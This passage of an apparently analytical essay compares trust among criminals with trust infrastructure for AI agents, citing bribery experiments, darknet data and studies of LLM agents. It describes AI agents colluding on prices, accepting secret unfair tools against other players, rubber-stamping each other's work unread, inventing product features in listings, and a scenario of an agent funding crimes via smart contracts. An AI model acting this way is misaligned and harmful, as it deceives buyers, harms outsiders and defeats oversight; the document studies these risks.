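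Total sales can also hide a real effect. If sales would have grown from 100 to 150 without the operation, a recovery to 100 still means that police prevented a third of the sales that would otherwise have happened. Onymous probably had no such hidden effect, since sales apparently doubled within two months. But there could be one in guarantee markets, where demand may have been growing for reasons unrelated to escrow.

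Darknet records do not include trade that moved to private messages or street corners. If buyers return to street dealers, a fall in online sales could mean more violence for people living nearby. The effect of disrupting money laundering is simpler to judge, because victims gain if fraudsters give up when they cannot find anyone reliable to launder stolen money. Victims' losses in the months after the action against Xinbi would therefore measure its success better than the number of channels that disappeared.

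## Experiments with people and with AI agents

A police operation changes many things at once, but researchers in a laboratory can remove one source of trust and keep the players, payoffs and penalties the same. They can also add up what outsiders lose. However, the crimes are only games with small prizes.

### A bribe that no court will enforce

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, had students at the University of Bonn play a game in which a firm can bribe an official. Each round, the firm can pay a fee of 2 talers, the game's currency, to offer the official up to 9. If she accepts, she receives three times the amount offered, because the same money means more to an official than to a large firm. She then makes either an honest decision, which gives each of them 36 talers, or one that favours the firm, which gives the firm 56 and her 30. The instructions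 never mentioned bribery and called the two player 1 and player 2.

If the firm sends 6 and the official returns the favour, each ends the round with 48, 12 more than without the bribe. But she could keep the money and decide honestly, which would give her 54 and leave the firm with 28. The firm could not enforce the deal in court, just as Everet the highwayman could not enforce his agreement with his partner.

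The same two people played 30 rounds together, and they knew when the game would end. Two purely selfish players would never exchange a bribe. In the last round the official gains nothing by returning a favour, so the firm has no reason to pay. Both can foresee this in round 29, so the firm has no reason to pay then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The students playing firms still offered bribes, averaging 4.58 talers per round across 18 pairs, and those playing officials made the favourable decision in 64.5 per cent of rounds. Firms offered about 2 talers more in the round after a favour than in the round after an honest decision. Bribes and favours both fell in the last few rounds, when the partners had little future business to lose. The partners had no guarantor or deposit, but the prospect of further bribes seems to have given officials much the same reason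 to keep their side of the deal.

In another version of the game, with 18 new pairs, each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both partners would lose everything they had earned and have to stop playing. Bribes in this version also harmed other players, but that harm by itself made no difference. A pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds had an 8.6 per cent chance of being caught. A bribe of 6 talers in every round raised a pair's earnings by at least a third, so a player who cared only about average earnings would have taken the risk. But the average offer fell to 2.93 talers, and officials made the favourable decision in about 43 per cent of rounds. Most players underestimated how quickly a small risk adds up, so their misjudgment of the danger cannot explain their caution.

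The firm's average offer was below 1 taler in five of the 18 pairs that faced the penalty, compared with one of the 18 pairs that did not. Those five pairs would never appear in prosecutors' files, because they did almost nothing that could be prosecuted. Neither partner could escape the penalty by confessing, so the result reflects fear of discovery and does not test the distrust that leniency programmes create.

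### Do people hold back when bystanders pay?

Another 18 pairs played without the penalty, but each favourable decision took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. The total loss of 48 talers is twice what a pair gains from a bribe of 6. The average offer was 4.52 talers, and officials made the favourable decision in 65.0 per cent of rounds. Both figures are almost the same as in the game where nobody else lost anything.

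The players were in much the same position as Bandiera's landowners, who each gained by hiring the mafia and lost when their neighbours did too. A pair gains by trading favours whatever the other pairs do. But if all nine pairs trade a bribe of 6, each player gets 48 talers from his own deal and loses 24 to the other eight deals, which leaves him with 24 instead of 36.

This was a weak test of conscience. Three talers were worth nine pfennigs, or about five euro cents. During the game, nobody saw the other pairs' decisions or learned how much money they had lost because of them. The deals harmed only people who could make deals of their own, so a student who assumed that the rest of the room was taking bribes may have felt entitled to do the same.

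People showed more restraint in later experiments. *Externality and framing effects in a bribery experiment* revisited the Bonn result and found that people offered fewer bribes when third parties stood to lose a lot and the game was described as petty corruption. Larger losses to third parties also made people less willing to accept bribes, however the game was described.

*Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2014) studied groups that harm outsiders by cooperating, such as sellers who stop competing. Many people are *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate as long as they expect their partners to do so. Engel and Zhurakhovska found that harm to outsiders significantly reduced this kind of cooperation. One partner's scruples could therefore make both partners less cooperative. If a seller suspects that his partner feels bad about overcharging customers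 and may lower the price, he has reason to lower his own first, even if he has no scruples himself.

*Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018), by contrast, describes sociological theories in which two partners grow closer when outsiders would gain from their falling out. When researchers do find restraint, it varies between people. In *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022), harm to a passive third party reduced cooperation mainly among women who were averse to guilt.

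I expect criminals to show less restraint than students. Someone who extorts shops for a living has already shown that he can tolerate the harm, and people who can't tolerate it have probably left the trade. So the Bonn result may be the better guide to how a gang treats outsiders, even though it looks like the exception among these experiments.

### A new official every round

The German federal government had just ordered regular rotation of staff in offices at risk of corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea with the version of the game that included both harm to others and the penalty. The only rule change was that firms and officials were paired with a new random, anonymous partner each round. An official could therefore no longer expect a firm she had helped to reward her in the next round.

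Fifty-four students took part in nine separate groups, each with three firms and three officials. Abbink compared these groups with the 18 fixed pairs from the earlier experiment.

| Version of the game | Average bribe offered (talers) | Favourable decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, no harm to others | 4.58 | 64.5% |
| Same partner, harm to others | 4.52 | 65.0% |
| Same partner, harm and penalty | 2.93 | 43.3% |
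| New partner each round, harm and penalty | 1.65 | 14.3% |

Rotation reduced bribes by almost half and harmful decisions by two-thirds. Part of the drop came from firms, which made no offer in two-thirds of rounds. Rotated officials who had accepted a bribe also returned the favour less often than officials with a fixed partner.

Each player loses 3 talers whenever one of the eight other pairs makes a harmful decision. Harmful decisions therefore cost the average player about 10 talers a round at a rate of 43.3 per cent, and about 3 at 14.3 per cent. (This ignores the few pairs that the penalty removed.) With the same payoffs and the same risk of discovery, pairs did about a third as much harm when partners could not rely on meeting again, a comparison that no study of a real mafia can make so cleanly.

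Abbink did not randomly assign students to fixed or changing partners, because the two sets of students played four months apart. Both sets came from the same campus and used the same software, and small differences between them are unlikely to explain an effect this large. Each group also had only three officials, so a firm met the same one about every third round, although the players did not know this. If they had guessed, rotation would probably have looked less effective than it was.

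Two later experiments support the same conclusion. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger than to a regular partner. German firms expected this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. A commitment device seems able to keep firms offering bribes without repeated contact, but not to fully replace that contact.

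Rotation worked in Bonn partly because the players had no way to learn about a new partner. Ratings like those on darknet markets might have undone much of the effect, but Abbink did not test this.

The stakes were also small. Students in the rotation experiment earned an average of about 36 marks (€18) for an hour and a half, whereas a real official might receive a year's salary and risk prison. A larger bribe is more tempting to accept, but also more tempting to keep without returning the favour, so we cannot use the experiments to predict how much bribery rotation would prevent in a ministry. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because it is predicted by theory and appeared in three experiments.

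### How pricing programs came to look like cartels

Experiments with AI agents, which are AI systems that act toward a goal with little supervision, began with simple pricing programs. One common type, a *Q-learner*, keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation. It tries many prices at random, updates the table, and gradually settles on the prices that have earned the most.

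In 2020 Calvano and colleagues let such programs compete as sellers. According to Sivachandran and Paleja, the programs kept prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the other retaliated. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

In 2024, Fish and colleagues released the first version of a similar study in which large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) set the prices. These models, too, charged more than competition would allow. To show that the models punished each other, Fish and colleagues relied on correlations between one seller's price and its rival's previous price, the models' written reasoning, and tests that restarted the models with plans planted in their notes.

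All three kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Prices can move together without collusion if each seller is choosing its most profitable response to its rival's latest price, as two petrol stations on the same road might. A model's written plans may also have little to do with what it does.

### Forcing one seller to cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a more direct test. They stop a running market, copy it, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Then they let the original and the copy continue and compare what the rival does in each. Both use the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's behaviour should come from the price cut. (This works less well for models that run on a company's own servers, where identical copies often give different answers.)

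Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the researchers force one down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, so its response is 1. A response above zero does not by itself show punishment, because a seller who cares only about this period's profit also lowers its price when a rival becomes cheaper, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut in this game. Tran and Yu look for a response above that level and for evidence that the cut is unprofitable.

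The researchers first checked that the test detects sellers known to punish price cuts. Q-learners in the pricing game answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money, which agrees with the 2020 study. A language model that the researchers had told to punish price cuts also did so.

They then tested nine language models with ordinary instructions to earn as much as they could. Only one, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, while a seller considering only the current period would have matched about 37 per cent of it. Despite this readiness to punish, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

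Several of the other models charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Qwen3-8B charged more than a monopolist would and earned less than it would have under competition. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should make no difference to a sensible seller, Qwen3-8B's price fell to about the monopoly level. The change of units altered six of the seven results they tested this way. These models seem to have picked prices partly because the numbers looked right.

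The test also casts doubt on the earlier statistical evidence. When Tran and Yu told one model, gpt-oss-20b, to care only about the current period, its prices still showed the correlation that Fish and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of punishment. Written threats were also unreliable evidence, because some models wrote about price wars or retaliation but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

Even Q-learners do not punish cheating in every market. Tran and Yu also gave them the true value of a share and had them trade it. Large orders move the price against all the traders, so they earn more if everyone holds back. The Q-learners held back almost as much as a cartel would, but when one traded more, the others did not react, and cheating was profitable. They had apparently tried larger orders, got poor results by chance, and stopped trying them too early.

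### The same price with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu's experiments with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, give the clearest evidence that prices alone prove little. Tran and Yu trained some copies of the model to sell against a rival that always matched their last price. These copies learned to keep their price high, because the rival would match any cut. Other copies, trained against a rival that kept undercutting the monopoly price, learned to match its cuts.

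They then paired each kind of seller with a copy of itself. Both pairs usually charged twice their cost, slightly more than a monopolist would, and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit.

| Sellers | Average price (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Rival's response to a price cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |
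| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a copycat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |

In the first trained pair, a seller that cut its price by 10 per cent gained about 0.39 of a period's competitive profit because its rival ignored the cut. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut, and the seller that made it lost about 0.18. Only the second pair therefore had an enforced agreement of sorts, even though customers paid the same price in both.

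The enforcement was fragile. Price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, because matching them was too mild a punishment. The figures in the table come from one training run, and only four of nine runs produced sellers that enforced a high price. In two of the others, the copies undercut each other until the high price was gone.

The two pairs need different remedies. Hiding each seller's prices from the other should weaken the pair that matches price cuts, but it would do little about a seller that charges twice its cost whatever its rival does. Better training or a new competitor is more promising for that seller.

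Sivachandran and Paleja tried removing the punishment. During training, they penalised Q-learners for treating a rival differently after it had cheated than after it had cooperated. This substantially reduced collusion in two kinds of market, as we would expect if punishment had been keeping prices high. But they also pushed the learners towards competitive play, so the loss of punishment may not explain the whole reduction.

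None of the small language models in Tran and Yu's experiments learned to wage a price war against an undercutting rival, though it would have deterred the rival and been profitable. The models hardly ever tried it. In nine training runs, each model did so between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to wage the war in 49 of 50 runs, with about 30 times as much experience. When the researchers forced some price wars into the language models' training, the models usually learned to wage them too, though mostly in situations like those they had trained on. The results therefore don't show that language models rarely learn to punish.

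Longer training or more capable models might therefore produce more enforcement. Tran and Yu tested only one model from a company's own servers in the pricing game, GPT-5.2, and the markets had two sellers and no regulator. The experiments show that high prices can arise without an enforced cartel, but not how often firms' real agents would reach high prices with or without one.

### Offers of an unfair advantage

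Pricing agents in these experiments had to find their own way to cooperate. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered a secret tool to agents playing games against each other. The tool was either a private channel to one other player or secret advice for the two of them, and the researchers told the agents it was unfair to everyone else. An agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

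In one of the games, Liar's Bar, this could hurt the other players. Four players take turns laying cards face down and saying what they are. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and each failed challenge brings the loser closer to elimination. Two secret partners can let each other's bluffs pass and save their challenges for the other two. In the second game, Cleanup, players gather apples and can freeze a rival for a few turns. Partners can agree never to freeze each other.

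Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The four smallest models accepted all 500 offers of each tool. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time.

Some of this behaviour came from the instruction to maximise survival and points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice 14 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent, but still always accepted the private channel. All eight models with publicly available weights behaved as before.

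The refusals also depended on the wording. When the offer no longer called the tool unfair, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the advice about half the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the advice 90 per cent. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offers. I find this less worrying than accepting openly unfair offers, since it is ordinary to accept a private channel to a partner if nobody has said what is wrong with it. But a refusal in a test may be a reaction to the word "unfair" rather than to the harm, and a criminal who wanted an agent's help could leave the word out.

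Requiring both partners to consent blocked some alliances. GPT-4.1 nearly always picked Claude as its partner for the secret advice, and Claude refused, so only 3 per cent of those offers led to a working alliance. Dafoe and colleagues suggested that tools that need several parties' consent may be safer. Here the requirement protected the other players, who stood to lose but had no say, only when one of the two partners objected. Mistral-7B and the two smaller LLaMA models accepted every invitation.

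Zeng and Rudzicz measured harm to players outside the alliance. Four small models played with and without the tools. When the tools worked as promised, the partners coordinated against the other players, which opened lasting gaps in the scores and made rewards less equal. The comparison with games played without the tools makes it reasonable to attribute the gaps to the tools.

It is less clear that trust caused the alliance. The secret advice in Liar's Bar told both partners not to challenge each other, so agents that only followed instructions would have produced the same alliance. Betraying a partner also carried no penalty. In the bribery game, the official lost something by returning a favour but did it anyway because of what might come next. To test whether agents can keep a harmful pact in the same way, researchers would need to give the partners a reason to cheat on each other.

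### Contracts between two agents

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a reason to cheat. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one needs the other's help. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5.

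In one version, the players can promise to pay for each other's later steps. A player who breaks such a promise saves a chip and gains 5 points. A partner who was relying on that step may never reach the goal, and then scores nothing.

The contracts address this problem. The players first negotiate who will provide the chips for which squares. Another language model then writes the agreement as a short list of terms. Once both players accept it, the game transfers the chips automatically. A player who has promised a chip but no longer has it when it is due scores zero. In a looser version, the other model acts as a guarantor that never has to threaten anybody. It reads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.

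Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. They measured the players' joint score, how evenly the players shared it, whether both reached the goal and how often they broke promises. They found that contracts can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves. This is good evidence that contracts help the partners, but the experiment could not measure harm to outsiders because the game had none.

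Those measures would not change if the contracts harmed an outsider. Suppose a third person lost 30 points every time the two players completed a contract. The best possible joint score would still be 140, and a pair that reached it would still count as fully successful. To find out whether a contract system is safe, researchers would have to include such a person in the game and count that person's losses.

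### Replacing one of two colluders

Rotation greatly reduced bribery among students, so an obvious remedy for collusion between AI agents is to replace an agent that has started to collude. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this on pairs of agents that check each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the full record of how the partner did it, but the record is too long to send. The agents earn points for correct verdicts, and accepting is usually correct. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents accept without having read the record.

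Once a pair had started colluding, he replaced one agent with a fresh agent running a different model and kept the reward in place. Collusion resumed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. It resumed more often than it arose between two fresh agents running the same two models, so the remaining agent's experience seems to have made collusion more likely.

Abbink changed the pairs every round, whereas the new agent stayed with the old one for several episodes, which gave them time to settle into a pattern. This difference may explain why the two results seem opposite. A closer parallel in a government office would be replacing one corrupt official and leaving her successor to deal with the same firm for years.

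The incentives differ even more. An official in the bribery game gives up 6 talers to do the firm a favour, and she gains only if the firm repays her. Rotation removes the firm's chance to reward her next time. Cahyono's agents earned points for their own verdicts, whether or not their partners accepted too. They did not need to trust each other, so each agent had the same reason to break the rule after its partner changed.

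This may not be collusion by the definition used for cartels, since nothing suggests that the agents kept to the arrangement because they feared punishment from each other. It is also unclear who was harmed, if anyone. Accepting usually earned the reward, so most of the work was presumably sound, and the figure of 69 runs measures rule-breaking rather than harm.

A fairer test of rotation would give agents a choice like the official's, where an agent loses points now by accepting bad work and benefits only if its partner returns the favour later. Researchers could then change the partners every episode and count how much bad work the agents accept.

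## What the evidence predicts for systems built for AI agents

Software companies and cryptocurrency developers are already building trust infrastructure for AI agents that deal with strangers. The evidence from crime suggests whom this infrastructure will help and whom it may harm. But agents differ from criminals in ways that could make the comparison invalid, so each prediction needs a test that could prove it wrong.

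### Payments and registries

Agents can already spend money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes x402, a standard that lets a website charge a visiting program in *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies whose issuers aim to keep their value steady. Mastercard's more conventional service, Agent Pay, started in Australia in January 2026, and Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). With Agent Pay, a cardholder authorises the agent, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

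Gong points out that a program cannot become a customer in conventional finance by itself, because someone has to open an account and pass identity checks. On a blockchain, a program needs only a wallet, which is an address and the secret key that controls the money there.

ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, provides public registries to help AI agents decide which strangers to pay. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file listing its services. The reputation registry stores clients' scores for an agent, each with up to two labels, such as "uptime". Anyone can read the scores, and anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can submit one. A third registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but it had not gone into service on the main blockchains by mid-May.

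Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file and a declared service | Ratings | Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | Typical cost of posting a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 3,058 | 98.7% | 5.5 cents |
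| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 29,444 | 100.0% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 122,798 | 99.3% | 0.27 cents |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents (7 per cent) had a valid file that listed a service, and a listed service may have no users. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings.

The scores are also easy to change. Suppose nine clients each give an agent 80. The registry sets practically no upper limit on a score, so a tenth reviewer who wants an average of 95 can post a single score of 230 (10 × 95 − 9 × 80). If the registry capped scores at 100, the same reviewer would need to post 27 perfect scores, which would cost about 7 cents on Base. Most agents have fewer ratings than this one, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that even with a cap, one perfect score would lift the typical agent's average to 90.

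They also looked for reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source, a sign that one person may control them all. These reviewers wrote 41 per cent of the ratings on Ethereum and more than 90 per cent on the other two blockchains. Without their ratings, 87 per cent of rated agents on Base would have none left. Some of these reviewers may be unrelated, because a platform that sets up wallets for its customers may fund them all from one account. Even if they are, the ratings still lack evidence behind them. On Base, 94 per cent of reviewers had sent no payments of the kind that x402 mainly uses.

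ERC-8004's designers warned about fake reviewers and expected other services to filter the ratings, so they did not intend anyone to rely on the raw average. But those services had barely appeared when the data ended, less than four months after the registry launched. At present the registry can hardly support trust between honest agents, let alone criminal ones, so the predictions concern versions that work.

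### Criminal smart contracts

The worry that such tools would serve criminals predates today's agents. In 2016 Ari Juels and colleagues studied criminal smart contracts, programs that pay automatically for a crime, and feared that these could "enable new underground ecosystems". For example, someone who wants stolen passwords could lock the payment in a contract that releases it once the passwords prove genuine. The buyer cannot back out, so the thief does not need to know or trust him. The contract enforces the kind of promise that a court would not enforce for Everet the highwayman.

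*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a scenario in which the buyer is an AI agent. Its owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme and later uses the proceeds to offer a reward, through a smart contract, for a serious crime. Whoever commits the crime can rely on the contract to pay, even if someone has since shut the agent down, and may never learn that the employer was a program. The agent could recruit honest suppliers in the same way, since a company that rents out computing power through a contract may not know or care who is paying.

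This argument is about what could happen, and the real incidents that Marino and Juels cite are of other kinds. One agent tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another sent $100,000 to an attacker who had covertly given it a command.

Smart contracts also depend on someone to report facts that a program cannot check. A program can check a password, for example, but not whether a building has burned down. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, consider this the main restriction on using smart contracts for agents' agreements in general. If the parties appoint a person or service to report the facts, they must again trust a guarantor.

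### Prediction 1: ratings will measure service to customers

A seller of stolen cards earns good ratings when the cards work, whatever happens to the cardholders. Ratings of AI agents are likely to leave out harm to third parties in the same way, because they come mostly from clients. The example measures in ERC-8004's specification include uptime, success rate, response time and revenue. An agent that writes convincing fake reviews to order could do well on all of them.

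More sophisticated rating systems can share the problem. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote the product listings. Under pressure to win sales, the models invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. Because a real marketplace often cannot check a seller's claims, the researchers designed a penalty based on buyers' complaints. It applies only to complaints above a threshold of about 7.5 per cent, so that honest sellers are not punished for the occasional mistaken complaint. It is harsher for highly rated sellers because buyers check their claims less.

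The penalty protected buyers in the simulation. The models also became more honest when lying reduced their sales and they received a prompt to reconsider their actions after each fall in their rating. But while a seller would lose reputation if 20 per cent of its buyers complained about false claims, a seller of forged invoices would lose none if every buyer was satisfied, even though the invoices cheated the buyers' employers.

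The prediction is an inference from the darknet evidence. Chan and colleagues come close to making it when they warn that better cooperation between agents could harm people outside the group, such as those less able to use the new tools.

The prediction that trust infrastructure will help harmful agents cooperate could turn out wrong for ERC-8004, because almost anyone can rate an agent in its registry. Darknet ratings come from buyers, whereas here a victim could also post a score and label it "fraud". Honest clients might then avoid that agent, but a fraudster looking for a money launderer would probably ignore the label or even take it as a recommendation.

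The prediction would be wrong if highly rated agents caused clearly less harm to people other than their clients than poorly rated agents doing the same kind of work. Researchers could test this by comparing ratings with victims' reports, as long as those reports were not used to calculate the ratings.

### Prediction 2: people without courts will gain most

Sicilian purse snatchers needed a private enforcer more than landowners did, because landowners had at least some access to courts. Marino and Juels apply the same reasoning to smart contracts, which they expect to help criminals who distrust each other and cannot sue. Criminals may also gain more from smart contracts than lawful users do, but this is a further inference.

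Suppose one deal in ten goes wrong, and the victim loses $100. A lawful business recovers $80 of that in court, so its expected loss is $2 per deal. A criminal recovers nothing, so the expected loss is $10. If an escrow service that prevents all cheating charges everyone $5 a deal, the criminal will buy it and the business will not.

However, many lawful users of agents cannot use courts either. Xiong and colleagues could attribute only 70 cents in received payments to the median agent on Base. Suing a stranger in another country over that amount is impractical. If agents mostly buy small amounts of data and computing time, automatic escrow may most benefit ordinary customers whose claims are too small for a court.

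An agent usually has an owner, a company or person who may be liable for what it does. Gong describes the human or institution as the legal principal even when software carries out the transaction. An agent that pays with its owner's bank card is roughly in the landowner's position. The comparison with purse snatchers fits only agents whose owners hide or have no lawful claim to enforce.

Criminals may also need less trust than before. A fraudster who used to hire ten strangers could instead run ten copies of one agent, which would have nothing to gain by cheating each other. The group would then need escrow only when dealing with outsiders, such as the person who converts its cryptocurrency to cash. In the experiments with secret tools, several small models joined every alliance they were offered, with no deposit or contract to bind the members.

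If a new escrow service raised lawful and unlawful trade by the same proportion, that would count against the prediction. The comparison would have to cover deals of similar size, because otherwise it might only show that small deals need escrow more than large ones.

### Prediction 3: portable records will speed recovery after a closure

Sellers who lost their ratings when the darknet market Evolution disappeared had to charge less for about three months. An agent's ratings under ERC-8004 sit on a blockchain, outside any marketplace, so clients could still look them up after a marketplace closed, and the agent would not need to cut its prices. This, too, is an inference, because no closure of a market for agents has tested it.

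Whether this prediction comes true depends on how reliable an agent's record is. Darknet sellers built their records over months of real deliveries, but an agent's owner can currently fake one for a few cents. The owner can also abandon a bad record by registering again. Since the identity token is transferable and ratings are attached to the agent's number, someone could buy an agent with a good record and use it to cheat. If clients know this, they will give old ratings little weight, and an agent that keeps its ratings will recover no faster than one that starts with none.

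Some agents exist on several blockchains, and Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between these agents' scores on different blockchains. This suggests that an agent's record on one blockchain is currently of little use for predicting its standing on another.

Fixing these weaknesses would make the prediction more likely to hold. The harder a record is to fake, the more an agent can benefit from it in a new market, whether that agent is honest or criminal.

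Permanent records would also help the police. When a reviewer withdraws a rating, the registry marks it as withdrawn but never deletes it. An investigator who links one agent to a crime could trace the wallets that paid for or praised it on every marketplace it has used. Criminals might therefore abandon valuable records after a raid, as some of Hansa's sellers seem to have done.

After Evolution closed, its sellers took about three months to get their old prices back. The prediction would be wrong if agents with portable records took about as long after a closure, or if they recovered no faster than agents without such records.

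### Prediction 4: guarantors can be stopped but can also steal

Evolution's operators stole their users' money, and American authorities seized funds linked to Xinbi, another guarantor. In both cases, the money was vulnerable because a third party held it.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, expect AI agents to face the same danger from mediators. If an agent sends a mediator an order large enough to push a price from $10 to $11, the mediator can buy at $10 before filling the order and then sell at $11. If agents rely on a mediator to confirm which program their partner is running, the partner could bribe the mediator to lie, and no single agent would have the evidence to expose the bribe. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend more research on cryptographic commitment devices that do not depend on one trusted operator.

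Marino and Juels point out that removing the operator makes harmful contracts hard to stop. Once such a contract is on a blockchain, its author usually cannot change it and the authorities cannot delete it. It can keep attracting victims long after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. The sources therefore state both halves of this prediction, but they recommend opposite things. Sun and colleagues want to protect users from operators, while Marino and Juels want someone to be able to intervene.

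Code rarely removes every operator. Somebody still decides the order in which a blockchain processes transactions, and the people who do this are Sun and colleagues' main examples of mediators who profit at users' expense. Marino and Juels acknowledge that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds and that exchanges can identify customers who turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Control has partly moved from the guarantor to these companies, which may know nothing about the deal.

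Smart contracts have an advantage over any human guarantor because users can read the code before they trust it. Evolution's customers could not inspect its operators' intentions. This advantage should make code more attractive to both honest and criminal users. But inspection does not catch everything, and Sun and colleagues mention a case in which somebody exploited a weakness in such a system, causing a $20 million loss.

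Yet the guarantee markets on Telegram grew to billions of dollars with human operators while smart contracts were widely available. One likely reason is that a smart contract cannot judge whether a fake investment website is good enough or whether a courier has handed over the cash. A language model could do this judging for AI agents, as in the experiment where one read two players' negotiations and decided what they had agreed. But the model would then be a guarantor itself, and whoever controlled it could corrupt it or switch it off.

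The first half of the prediction would be wrong if, per dollar held, operators stole no more from escrow than thieves stole from funds held by code. The second half would be wrong if authorities could stop harmful contracts that have no operator as quickly as they close an ordinary guarantee market.

### Prediction 5: rewarding defectors will work where punishment alone does not

Italy's rewards for mafia defectors appear to have strengthened deterrence, whereas arrests alone did not slow the growth of Japan's yakuza. The evidence on leniency for company cartels is weaker, so the fifth prediction is the least certain, even before anyone applies it to AI.

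Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose leniency for agents that report collusion. The first agent to report and hand over its logs would escape punishment, and agents that reported later would receive less leniency. They argue that this would make colluding agents distrust each other. The claim that leniency would work where punishment fails is an inference from the human cases.

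They also describe a rule by Banerjee (2023) for pricing programs, which protects a seller that abandons a high price. The two firms from the theory section show how it could work. With d = 0.9, keeping a price of 10 is worth 500 to each firm. A firm that undercuts its partner earns 100 once and then nothing, because the partner competes from then on. Now suppose the marketplace promises to top up the undercutting firm's income to 50 a period for as long as its partner retaliates. Undercutting is then worth 100 + 450 = 550, so both firms want to cut first and the agreement collapses. If everyone foresees this, the marketplace may never have to pay. But it needs to tell retaliation apart from ordinary competition, or it will subsidise sellers whose rivals simply charge less.

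Punishment alone can work when a supervisor sees the collusion and controls the agents' training. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024), who penalised pricing programs during learning for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. A company could do this with its own agents. When agents belong to different companies, nobody controls all their training, and they may hide their collusion, so rewarding defectors is more likely to matter.

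Copies of the same model could defeat a leniency program. In the earlier example, collusion was worth 100 to each firm, the fine was 300, and a coin toss decided who went free if both confessed. Two copies of one model with the same information may expect to make the same decision. They would then stay silent, because joint silence would earn each of them 100, while joint confession would lose each of them 150 on average. To change this, the authorities would have to offer the first to confess a reward of more than 500 on top of immunity, which would make it profitable to start colluding just to collect the reward. Copies that work for different owners may have different instructions and information, so their decisions might not match this closely.

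Other agents may have nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues point out that programs can learn to keep prices high without representing this as an agreement. Qwen3-8B charged high prices without reacting to its rival, so it had no partner to betray.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would let agents collude in secret and offer some groups a reward for the first agent to report it, while other groups faced only a penalty with the same average loss. If both kinds of group colluded equally often, the prediction would be wrong.

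### What the safeguards would cost

Xiong and colleagues want every rating to refer to a real payment or task. This would remove most of the present ratings, but an owner could still pay his own agent through a second wallet and get the money back, losing only the fees. The rule would also exclude ratings from people who never hired the agent, including those whose savings it helped to steal. It would therefore make the first prediction more likely to come true.

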